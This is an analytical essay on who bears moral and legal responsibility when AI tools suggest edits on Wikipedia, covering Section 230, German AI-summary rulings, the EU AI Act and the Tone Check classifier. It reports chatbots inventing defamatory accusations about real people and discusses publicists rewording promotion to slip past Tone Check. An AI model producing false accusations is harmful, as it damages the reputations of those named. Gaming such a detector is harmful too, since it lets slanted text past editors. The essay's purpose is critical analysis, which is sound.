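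Elish's idea of a crumple zone is about people who take the blame for something they had little control over. It is sometimes stretched into a claim that the human is never to blame, but it doesn't cover an editor with 20 years' experience who accepts 50 suggestions without reading them. It fits newcomers well. A platform creates a crumple zone, intentionally or not, when it shows newcomers model-written advice they can't assess and then reminds them that they are responsible for their edits.

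When a newcomer follows a bad suggestion, the patroller should undo the edit, explain the problem kindly and report the suggestion to the platform. An official warning would wrongly hold the newcomer responsible for the bad suggestion. But the patroller can only respond this way if the edit history shows that the change came from a suggestion.

### Could it be nobody's fault?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge what each official had contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than blame whoever sits at the top or the whole group. The table above takes roughly the same approach to AI suggestions.

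One objection is that dividing responsibility may leave some of the harm unassigned. Ten engineers could each make a small, forgivable omission and together produce a prompt that misleads thousands of people. The usual answer is that the organisation is responsible, because it can set up reviews that catch what individuals miss. That works inside the Wikimedia Foundation, but less well between the Foundation and a provider, because no organisation contains both and could review their combined work. The platform comes closest to filling that role, since it combined the parts and can separate them again.

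In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the more radical argument that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine that learns does. He called this the responsibility gap. Responsibility requires some control, he reasoned, but such machines can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted, even in principle. Language models seem to fit his description, since nobody at Google decided that Gmail should assume an investor was a man.

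A platform can know that it will make mistakes without being able to predict each one. A newspaper can't predict its next misprint, but it still employs proofreaders and prints corrections. If a platform's tests show that 10% of its suggestions are bad and it displays 10,000 of them, it can expect about 1,000 bad ones, and it has decided that the 9,000 good ones justify them. It is responsible for that decision and for how it treats the people affected. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues more broadly that people hold each other responsible in several different ways, and that at least some of these still apply when learning machines are involved.

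A small gap remains, because a fault might exist that nobody knew about and no reasonable test would have found. Blaming anyone for it would be unfair, but somebody still has to explain what happened and fix it, just as a person who accidentally knocks over a stranger's drink offers to buy another.

The platform should usually answer to its users first, and then take the matter up with the model provider. Cobbe and colleagues' definition of accountability helps to explain why. On their account, an organisation is accountable when it has to explain itself to a forum, meaning a body that can question it and impose consequences. Wikipedia's volunteers are a forum for the Foundation, and a fairly fierce one, as the halt to the article summaries showed. They are not a forum for Alibaba or Google, so if the Foundation referred them to the provider, the company would have no need to reply.

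### Four cases

Suppose a live tool used the hackathon's poor prompt, which left out the Manual of Style's exemption for quotations, and told editors to remove the word "landmark" from a quotation. The platform would be responsible, because its engineers had the guideline, controlled the prompt and could have restored the exemption in one line. A model with OpenAI's default on subjective terms might have made the exception anyway, but a platform shouldn't rely on the model to correct its instructions. The volunteers wouldn't be at fault, because their guideline was right. They would share some responsibility only if they had reviewed and approved the prompt after staff pointed out the missing exemption.

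Next, suppose the model had a **hidden leaning that the provider knew about**. For example, the provider's own tests had shown that the model undervalued right-leaning newspapers, and it released the model without mentioning this. Here the provider bears most of the responsibility, because it could easily have disclosed the leaning in a paragraph. This also applies to an open-weight release, since the provider could have disclosed the leaning without knowing how any platform would use the model. The platform still has to correct the suggestions and tell its editors. It also deserves some blame if it used the model to rate newspapers and never checked for political bias, which is an obvious thing to check. If the provider had disclosed the leaning and the platform hadn't read the disclosure, most of the responsibility would move to the platform.

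A **silent model update** is harder to judge. If a provider changes a rented model without notice, keeps the same name, and the tool starts to flag British spellings, the provider is responsible for the change, since only the provider knew about it and could easily have announced it. The platform is responsible for how long the problem lasts. It could run a few hundred passages with known answers through the model every night and look into any sudden shift in the results. If it did this and paused the tool the next day, it did what anyone could reasonably ask. If British editors complained for three months before the platform investigated, it is responsible for most of that time. And if the platform had chosen a model name like "chat-latest", the update wasn't really silent, because the provider had said that the model would change.

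Finally, consider a **platform that skipped local testing**. It tried its tool in English, was pleased with the results and switched it on in a dozen other languages. The platform can't plead ignorance here, because it could have found out. How much it could have found out depends on how common the fault is. If a share p of suggestions has a certain fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n suggestions is

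1 − (1 − p)^n.

| How common the fault is | Suggestions to check for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | About 60 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

A fluent editor could probably check 60 style suggestions in an afternoon, so a platform has no good excuse for missing a fault that affects one suggestion in 20. Covering twelve languages would take twelve editors and 720 suggestions. Checking 3,000 suggestions per language would be a lot to ask of volunteers for a tool that flags commas and weasel words, but reasonable for one that comments on living people. These figures hold only if the checkers recognise the fault when they see it, so they need to know the local rules.

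If the fault was so rare that a reasonable test would have missed it, skipping the test didn't cause the harm, though the platform was still careless to skip it.

The provider has only a small share of the responsibility in this case, because no provider can test its model against the style guides of every Wikipedia. But if it overstated how well the model handles Bengali, for example, it should answer for that.

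### Can the Wikimedia Foundation stay out of editorial decisions?

The Foundation states in its terms of use that it doesn't take an editorial role. This is a fair description for ordinary articles, and volunteers would object strongly if that changed.

The description is harder to maintain once the Foundation chooses and prompts a model to suggest edits. A model-written card may tell an editor that a particular sentence breaks the neutrality policy, in words that no volunteer has approved. One could reply that the Foundation has always shaped editing through its software without being thought of as an editor, but a button that makes citations easier to add doesn't judge whether a particular sentence breaks policy.

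So the Foundation can reasonably disclaim responsibility for what volunteers write, but not for the changes its own tool suggests. But taking this responsibility seriously could draw the Foundation further into content policy. Staff would have to interpret the Manual of Style to decide whether a suggestion about "landmark" was wrong, and interpreting the manual is the volunteers' job.

The most sensible division is for volunteers to set the standard and for the Foundation to be responsible for meeting it. Volunteers could decide, for example, which rules the tool may apply and how many false flags they will tolerate. Foundation staff would measure the tool's performance, publish the results and switch it off if it fell short. Volunteers would be responsible for a badly chosen standard, but only if they had enough information to choose and the power to refuse the tool altogether. Letting them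 edit a settings page after launch doesn't meet those conditions.

This arrangement also depends on having enough volunteers. English Wikipedia can find dozens of people to debate a guideline on language models, but a small language edition may have only a handful of regular editors, who are busy writing articles and don't particularly want to supervise a model. If none of them has time to set a standard, their silence doesn't count as consent, and the Foundation remains responsible for both the standard and the results.

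## Who is legally liable for a model's suggestion?

Suppose a Wikipedia article about a charity's former treasurer contains the sentence "She resigned in 2019, while police were investigating one of the charity's suppliers for fraud." A suggestion card offers to shorten it to "She resigned in 2019 while police were investigating her for fraud." An editor accepts the change, and the new sentence stays in the article for a month.

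The treasurer could sue for defamation, which is roughly a false statement made to other people that damages someone's reputation. She might sue the editor, the Wikimedia Foundation or the company that trained the model. Contract terms may decide which of them pays in the end, but she never agreed to those terms. No court in the United States or Europe seems to have decided a case like hers, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about flatmate listings, search boxes and chatbots.

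### Section 230 and the missing "not"

If the editor had made up the accusation without help, American law would very likely protect the Foundation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that came from "another information content provider", but it would not protect the editor who wrote the sentence. A New Jersey court dismissed a literary agent's claims against the Foundation under Section 230 in 2008.

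Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A platform and a user can therefore both be providers of the same sentence, in which case the platform loses its protection for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the law doesn't stop courts from holding services responsible for information they have developed themselves.

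The leading case on what counts as development is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided in 2008. The website required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, using menus that the company had written. It then matched people by their answers. The judges held that the company had helped to develop those answers, but not what users typed into an open comments box. Their test was whether a service contributes materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. (The company won in 2012 anyway, because the court decided that the housing law didn't cover the choice of a flatmate.)

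The judges also said that a website operator who corrects a user's spelling or trims a post keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork", because the edit creates the libel. In the treasurer's case, the suggestion card did much the same thing to a harmless sentence about a supplier.

On the most natural reading, then, the card's wording isn't third-party content. The Foundation would still have some arguments:

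- **The editor was free to refuse.** Roommates.com made its users answer, while the card was only a proposal. This is a real difference, and some judges might find it decisive. But the definition covers anyone partly responsible for creating the information, and a person can help to write a libel without forcing anyone to publish it.
- **The model only reworked existing text.** EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), from a digital rights group, argues that the law applies when an AI aggregates what is already online, even if the result is defamatory, but not when the AI fabricates something harmful. It sees a large grey area where the output blends the AI's material with the user's. Every word in the card except "her" was in the original sentence, but the accusation was new.
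- **The model provider is the "other" provider.** The Foundation didn't train the model. However, it wrote the prompt and chose the text to send, so it would probably be responsible "in part".

Section 230 also protects users. California's Supreme Court held in 2006 that it protected a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. Oddly, if the card's wording is the Foundation's information, the platform would lose its protection, while the editor who clicked "accept" could gain it by claiming to have merely passed the wording on. An editor who had reworked the sentence would have a weaker claim.

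The Foundation would be much safer if the card had only flagged the original sentence as unclear and the editor had then written the accusation, because a flag doesn't supply a false statement, even if it may prompt one.

No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a generative model's own words. The Congressional Research Service notes that the question came up at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, where Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not extend to content an AI generates, and in comments by the law's main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who took a similar view. The libertarian magazine *Reason* disagrees, and its *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) warns that excluding generative AI could slow innovation and deprive people of useful tools.

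Some judges have read the protection narrowly even in cases that don't involve generative AI. In July 2025 a federal court in California denied it to a data broker, stating that it doesn't apply to a defendant who "contributes to or shapes the content at issue". Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, criticizes the use of "shaping", which is not in the statute and could describe almost anything a platform does. The provider of a suggestion tool would have trouble claiming the protection under that standard, since the tool's purpose is to shape what people write.

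In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the Foundation's home state of California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. The posts collected in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, on the technology site Techdirt, include fierce criticism of the ruling. Mike Masnick argues there that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. For a nonprofit, winning after two years of litigation can still be very expensive.

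### Does claiming editorial freedom weaken the immunity?

In American constitutional law, editorial judgement mostly means a speaker's choice of what to publish, which the First Amendment protects against the government. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court held that the First Amendment protected editors' choices about content and treatment, whether or not those choices were fair.

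*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

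Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about AI. She thought that if people at a platform decide to remove certain views and use an algorithm to find them, the choice is theirs. She was less sure that any human being has made an expressive choice when owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove whatever is hateful.

Barrett's question is very close to the problem of implicit editorial judgements. A platform's constitutional claim is weakest where a model's default decides the outcome, because the platform may be unable to point to anyone who made the choice. Barrett wrote only for herself, so no court has to follow her.

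This protection would matter if, for example, a state required Wikipedia's suggestions to be politically balanced. It wouldn't do much against the treasurer's claim, because newspapers have full editorial freedom and still pay damages for libel.

A platform that describes its suggestions as protected editorial judgement could even help the treasurer, because her lawyer could quote that description against it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the child. Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they can't also be information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 didn't cover them.

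Many lawyers and commentators reject this reasoning, and Masnick has called the decision "pure poppycock". They point out that Congress passed Section 230 to let websites make editorial choices about other people's posts without becoming liable for them. Similarly, a bookshop owner expresses a taste by choosing books for the window display, but does not become their author. In 2025 a third federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, held that arranging users' content with an algorithm is a publisher's activity, which Section 230 protects.

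The critics have the better reading of the statute, but that wouldn't protect the Foundation. A user made the video in *Anderson*, and the dispute was over who was responsible for recommending it. Here the model wrote the false words, so under *Roommates.com* the Foundation could lose its protection even if *Anderson* was wrongly decided. *Anderson* would matter more for a tool that only ranked text written by users, such as one that suggested restoring an older version of a sentence.

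### Would the treasurer win in an American court?

A defendant who loses Section 230's protection can still win the case. If the treasurer is a public figure, she has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If she is a private person, as a former charity treasurer probably is, most states require her to prove only negligence.

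The actual malice test is hard to apply to a model. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains that a plaintiff suing an organisation has to show that the people there responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Nobody at the Foundation read the card before the editor did, and the model has no state of mind for a court to examine.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it and never published it. The court based its decision partly on the product's warnings. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

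The treasurer's position is better in one important way, because the journalist had seen warnings about ChatGPT, while the article's readers would see an ordinary sentence in an encyclopedia. The Foundation could reply that it warned the editor, who ignored the warning. That may help it against a charge of negligence, but it wouldn't make the published sentence less believable to readers.

In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google over 22 statements its AI tools had made about him, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. It didn't rely on Section 230 in this motion and assumed for the sake of argument that a model's output can be defamatory, so the decision settles neither question.

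Part of Starbuck's evidence was the chatbot's output. According to his complaint, this included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and a report that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams called the bias theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence, because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, also calls this theory the sensational part of the case. The theory seems unlikely to survive a trial, because a model that invents criminal records can also invent facts about its own training.

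Starbuck's letters to Google are more useful to people like the treasurer. He had complained to its legal department twice before the statements he is suing over. Once somebody at a company has read a complaint, it is harder to argue that nobody there knew. Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta and dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

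*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may be the closer comparison. Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued in March 2025 because Google's AI had reported that the state's attorney general had taken legal action against the company. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had cancelled their contracts because of this claim. Wolf River, like the treasurer, is not famous and complains of a false accusation of dishonesty. It can also name people who apparently believed the accusation, which Walters could not. There seems to be no published ruling yet on whether Google is liable.

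The model provider would be harder to sue than the Foundation. If the Foundation had rented the model, the provider's computers would at least have produced and sent the sentence. A provider that only released the weights months earlier never handled the article, so it is hard to argue that it published anything about the treasurer.

### Google's autocomplete in Germany

European courts began dealing with software suggestions well before chatbots. In Germany, when people typed a businessman's name into Google, it suggested adding "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He and his company sued. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, two lower courts ruled against them on the grounds that everyone knew the feature merely reflected what other people had searched for.

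The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) disagreed in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It held that a suggestion can convey a message about a person, and that Google was in principle responsible for the suggestions in this case because its own program had produced them. Google also couldn't use the exemption for companies that merely store other people's information. Stanford's WILMap summary, *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, describes the court as treating Google as a creator of content.

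But the court held that Google had no general duty to check suggestions in advance and would normally be liable only once it knew of a violation. The case went back to the appeal court in Cologne, which found that Google had met its duty over "Betrug" by removing the suggestion quickly.

This ruling partly fits a suggestion card. In both cases the platform's software offers words that nobody at the platform has read, and a person decides whether to use them. Under the 2013 rule, the Foundation's main duty would be to act when the treasurer complains. But the card makes a complete accusation rather than hinting at one by putting "fraud" after a name, and its words don't come from other people's searches.

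### Munich and Berlin disagree about AI summaries

A Munich court considered a fuller kind of AI statement in LG München I (2026), decided on May 28. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had described a publishing house as known for dubious business practices and linked it to unrelated companies. One source cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

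The court held Google directly liable for the summaries as its own statements. The AI had written them in its own words, under its own headings, and had made claims that weren't in any of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court distinguished the 2013 case because autocomplete proposes a question, whereas the summary had answered one, beginning with "Yes".

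Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court was not persuaded, because a newspaper can be liable for a false front page even if the article inside corrects it, and a summary would be far less useful if readers had to check everything in it. The court considered limiting Google's duty to cases where somebody has complained, but didn't need to decide this because the publisher had complained and Google hadn't compared the summary with its sources.

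The Munich court also considered an issue similar to the one Barrett raised. German law gives opinions strong protection, and some of the statements about the publisher counted as opinions. But the court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the statements, so they expressed nobody's conviction. It still held Google responsible for them as its own. In both the United States and Germany, then, a platform may find it harder to claim a speaker's rights when a model chose the words.

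The publisher won an order against repetition rather than damages, and it lost on two of its points. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the decision isn't final and that Google said it would appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory does have a precedent. In September 2025, a Hamburg court had already issued an injunction against the AI company xAI over a false statement its chatbot Grok made about a campaign group.

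Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took a different view. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites and that the search company merely provides the technical framework. The law firm thinks this better reflects how AI search works. But the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions don't directly conflict. The Munich reasoning is more convincing for a false accusation that appears in none of the sources, because the treasurer has no original author to sue.

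In her case, the Foundation showed the card to one editor, whereas Google showed its summary directly to the public. A court could treat the card as the Foundation's statement and the article as the editor's. It could also decide that the Foundation started the process that led to the article. The Munich judgment doesn't settle this.

### Does the hosting exemption survive?

European law has its own version of Section 230, but its protection depends on what the company knows. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores information at a user's request isn't liable for it unless the company knows that the information is illegal and fails to act quickly. Even when a company is exempt, courts can order it to stop an infringement.

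The card doesn't qualify, because no user asked the Foundation to store it. The published sentence might, since an editor submitted it. The Foundation would then have to show that it had not played an "active role", the EU Court of Justice's term for involvement that gives a platform knowledge of the content or control over it.

In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the court held that eBay could lose the exemption for listings where it had helped sellers, for example by improving the presentation of their offers. In a 2021 case about YouTube, it held that automatic indexing and recommendations alone did not remove the exemption. A card that supplies a replacement sentence is closer to the help eBay gave sellers, while a general prompt to add a source is closer to YouTube's recommendations. No ruling seems to address a model that rewrites a user's text.

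The treasurer also has rights that the Munich publisher lacked, because Europe's data protection law covers living people and not companies. The law requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask for false data to be corrected or erased. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace couldn't use the hosting exemption to escape its data protection duties over a false advertisement about a woman. Wikipedia would probably rely on the special rules for journalism and free expression, which vary by country.

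A European judgment may be hard to enforce against the Foundation in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts can't enforce a foreign defamation judgment that conflicts with the First Amendment or Section 230. Whether the treasurer could collect money in California would therefore depend partly on the earlier question about "another information content provider".

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

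The EU's AI Act distinguishes the organisation that supplies an AI system from the one that uses it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, explain both roles. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, meaning that it decides whether and how to use the system. One organisation can be both.

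The Act also has separate rules for providers of general-purpose *models*. Alibaba is the provider of Qwen, but the Foundation builds the suggestion tool around it and offers the tool under its own name. The Foundation is therefore probably the provider of the AI system, even though it has never trained the model.

A newspaper that uses a ready-made writing assistant is only a deployer. In the Commission's example, a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing one, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The original supplier remains responsible for the original system.

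Article 25 of the Act sets out when a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, such as some of those used in hiring. This happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A tool for copyediting an encyclopedia wouldn't normally be high-risk.

Becoming the provider of the underlying model takes much more. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand Wikipedia passages would fall far below that, and a prompt involves no training.

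Under Article 53, model providers must give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in the Act's Annex XII includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats and the origin of the training data, but it doesn't specifically include what post-training rewarded. A separate list for the authorities does include what the provider designed the model to optimise for. A regulator may therefore learn more about a model's editorial tendencies than the platform that shows the model's suggestions to editors.

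The Act also exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A platform that downloads an exempt model can test it more freely, but the model's maker doesn't have to give the platform this documentation.

### When is an editor's review enough?

Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

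The European Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, to examine the substance deliberately, and at least to check the facts. A spelling check or a cursory approval doesn't count, so clicking "accept" isn't necessarily a review. The editor in the example would fail this test, because comparing the card with the source would have exposed the error.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the Commission wants the responsible person or organisation to be publicly identifiable. A newspaper can meet both conditions with its normal procedures. But the exception no longer applies if the newspaper runs the approved article through an AI tool again and the tool changes the substance, which could happen with a last-minute headline rewrite.

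These rules fit Wikipedia badly. An unpaid editor who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no duties as a deployer, but someone acting on an organisation's behalf falls under that organisation's duties. The Foundation would deny that volunteers act on its behalf. It could also argue that it isn't a deployer, since platforms that merely distribute other people's AI text aren't deployers, but this argument is weaker when the AI is the Foundation's own.

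If the Foundation is a deployer, its usual denial of any editorial role makes it hard to claim the editorial responsibility that the exception requires. If it did accept that responsibility, a claimant could cite this as evidence of an active role and argue that the Foundation had lost the hosting exemption. American platforms have a similar problem after *Anderson*. The two European rules have different purposes, though, and a court could decide that taking responsibility for labelling doesn't make anyone the author of every article.

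Providers of generative systems have a separate duty to mark their output in a machine-readable way. This duty doesn't apply to tools that assist with standard editing, such as grammar correction, or to changes that don't substantially alter a text's meaning. The card was presumably meant to save a few words, but it changed who was under investigation. The provider of a copyediting tool can't be sure in advance which of its edits will substantially alter the meaning.

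Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law didn't postpone the disclosure duty or its exception for reviewed text. Within Article 50, it delayed only the marking duty, until December 2, 2026, for systems on the market before August 2026.

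Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The treasurer would get none of this money. As LG München I noted, the Act lets people complain to an authority and leaves their other legal remedies unchanged. Labelling the sentence as AI-written wouldn't make it lawful.

### Is a bad suggestion a defective product?

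The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It wouldn't cover a card from a tool launched earlier, unless a later substantial change made the tool count as new.

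The directive almost certainly wouldn't help the treasurer anyway. It covers death, personal injury, property damage and data loss, but not damage to reputation. Its introductory text also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The Court of Justice had already ruled similarly in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

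Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. If the accusation had made the treasurer ill, her lawyers could argue that the tool was defective software and not merely a source of bad information. They would have to persuade a court that a suggestion tool differs from a newspaper in this respect. The Foundation might reply that it supplies free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, which the directive exempts.

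### Who is exposed?

The European column relies mainly on German rulings, because defamation law differs between EU countries.

| Possible defendant | United States | European Union | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor who accepted the false sentence | Exposed for publishing it, though a court would have to find fault | Exposed under national law, but has no AI Act duties for purely personal use | Whether Section 230 protects a user who passes on the platform's own suggestion |
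| Platform that supplied the sentence | Probably unprotected by Section 230, but the treasurer must still prove fault | At risk of a court order, especially after a complaint, and possibly of damages | Whether the statement is still the platform's once an editor publishes it |
| Platform that only flagged the original | Probably protected by Section 230 | Probably exempt as a host until it learns of the problem | Whether a misleading flag can be a material contribution or an active role |
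| Provider of a rented model | Possible defendant, but fault is hard to prove | Possible defendant, though the Munich ruling concerned a company that showed the text to the public itself | Whether a supplier behind a platform has published anything |
| Provider of downloaded weights | Very little exposure | Very little for defamation, and no Article 50 duties for the model alone | Whether failing to disclose a known fault would change this |
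| Volunteers who wrote the style rules | Almost no exposure, since a general rule makes no claim about the treasurer | The same | Whether approving a tool's prompt would change this |

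## Would fine-tuning, more context or community control solve the problem?

Courts may eventually decide who pays for a suggestion like the one about the treasurer, but it would be better if no editor saw it. To prevent such suggestions, a platform could train the model on its own community's decisions, give it more of the facts an editor would look up, or let volunteers control how the tool behaves. The Wikimedia Foundation has already tried the first approach in Tone Check, a feature that warns people about promotional or otherwise slanted wording as they write.

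### Training a model on Wikipedia's own edits

Tone Check uses a version of BERT, a small language model that staff trained to sort text into categories rather than write it. Wikipedia's page *Edit check/Tone Check* explains the need for it with an analysis from October 2024. On English Wikipedia, 56% of newer editors' additions contained peacock words, the site's name for puffery. Volunteers reverted 22% of those additions and left the rest. Some of the rest probably slipped through, but others must have been acceptable. A model trained on volunteers' decisions might be able to identify the acceptable ones, which a list of words can't do.

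The first attempts were poor. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025), staff found about 2,000 promotional edits, half of the data, by looking for the notice that volunteers place on articles full of peacock words. Four early models classified 53% to 62% of test articles correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Generic models did about as well in the neutrality experiment, although that test used single passages.

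The most accurate of the four models caught 45% of the promotional articles and wrongly flagged about 22% of the rest. Staff warned that far fewer than half of real edits would be promotional. If one in ten were, only about 18% of the model's flags would be right.

Staff planned to retrain the model, and volunteers in five languages later reviewed its classifications. By default, Tone Check now shows a warning only when the model's confidence is at least 0.8. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org* reports that, in testing, this threshold matched volunteers' own sorting of edits 95% of the time. This probably means volunteers agreed with 95% of the warnings, which would be an excellent result. But Tone Check shows no warning in doubtful cases, while the generic models in the neutrality experiment had to give an answer every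 time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the threshold rather than the training.

In September 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began a randomised test of Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Its *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) covers the first two weeks. Warnings appeared in 125 of 1,377 published additions (9%), and in 57% of those the writer declined at least one. The warnings didn't seem to put many people off, since 66.7% of those who saw one went on to publish, compared with 68.3% for similar edits in the control group. Volunteers also reverted the edits less often, by 5.3% on desktop and 19% on mobile. The numbers are small, and staff said they needed more data to confirm them.

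The Wikimedia Foundation has since made Tone Check a default feature on its partner wikis, according to the task list in its *Create way for volunteers to review and offer feedback about Tone Check*.

### Could Tone Check teach people to hide bias?

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Editing team/Community Conversations* records the worries of about 15 English Wikipedia volunteers who discussed the feature with staff on June 10, 2025. Someone writing an advertisement could keep rewording it until the warning disappeared, replacing "iconic" with subtler wording that people would also find harder to spot. Patrollers would then lose a useful clue, because blatant praise often leads them to editors with a conflict of interest. If the Foundation released the model openly, people could run it themselves to produce slanted text that Wikipedia's tools might miss.

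The last worry is the least specific to Tone Check, since anyone can already ask a chatbot to write subtle promotion. The other two are harder to dismiss, and the experiment can't show whether they are justified. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* gives the experiment's main measures of quality as the share of additions without biased language and the share that volunteers don't revert. Staff planned to use the Tone Check model itself to detect biased language. If a company's publicist learned to write subtler promotion, both measures would improve.

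Staff could find out by giving experienced editors a mix of finished edits from both groups, with the sources, and asking which were slanted. The safeguards that volunteers proposed might also help. One was to tag edits that would trigger a warning, before anyone saw the feature, so that patrollers could see who was writing them. Others were to turn Tone Check off on pages that attract bad-faith editing and to limit how often one person can trigger it. Staff set no limit for the experiment and planned to see whether they needed one.

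Newcomers who write puffery because they think it sounds good will write better if they learn to avoid it. They probably far outnumber publicists, but one determined publicist can do more damage to an article.

### Whose edits does the model learn from?

Fine-tuning replaces the provider's norms with those in past edits, so somebody has to choose the edits. In *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict which sentences need a citation. They took their examples from featured articles, which editors rate highest, and labelled a sentence as needing a citation only if it already had one.

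They trained the model on 100,000 sentences in five languages, tested it on 30,000 in ten, and compared it with off-the-shelf models that received only a prompt:

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | Cited sentences flagged | Uncited sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that the Foundation uses | 0.750 | 68% | 74% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B, compressed | 0.619 | 57% | 78% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.595 | 57% | 56% | 43% |
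| Mistral 7B | 0.557 | 52% | 89% | 84% |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random sentence that needs a citation than to a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. (The last column follows from the precision and recall that the researchers report.)

The trained model was clearly better, and it took only 0.02 seconds per sentence, compared with more than three for the larger Llama. The researchers chose prompted models that the Foundation might realistically run itself one day, and these all date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. The comparison also favours the trained model because it had learned from the same kind of labels that the test used.

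Even so, the trained model would flag 39% of the uncited sentences in Wikipedia's best articles as needing a citation. Some of those sentences may already have a source, since a footnote at the end of a paragraph can cover several sentences, but a newcomer who saw the suggestion wouldn't know that.

The German articles show how much the choice of examples matters. The typical featured article has citations on 23% of its sentences in German, compared with 40 to 57% in the other nine languages. German editors often list their literature at the end instead of attaching it to particular sentences. A model trained on German articles learns that most sentences don't need a footnote, while one trained mainly on English articles would keep prompting German editors to add them. Neither model would be mistaken about verifiability, because the two communities have different citation habits.

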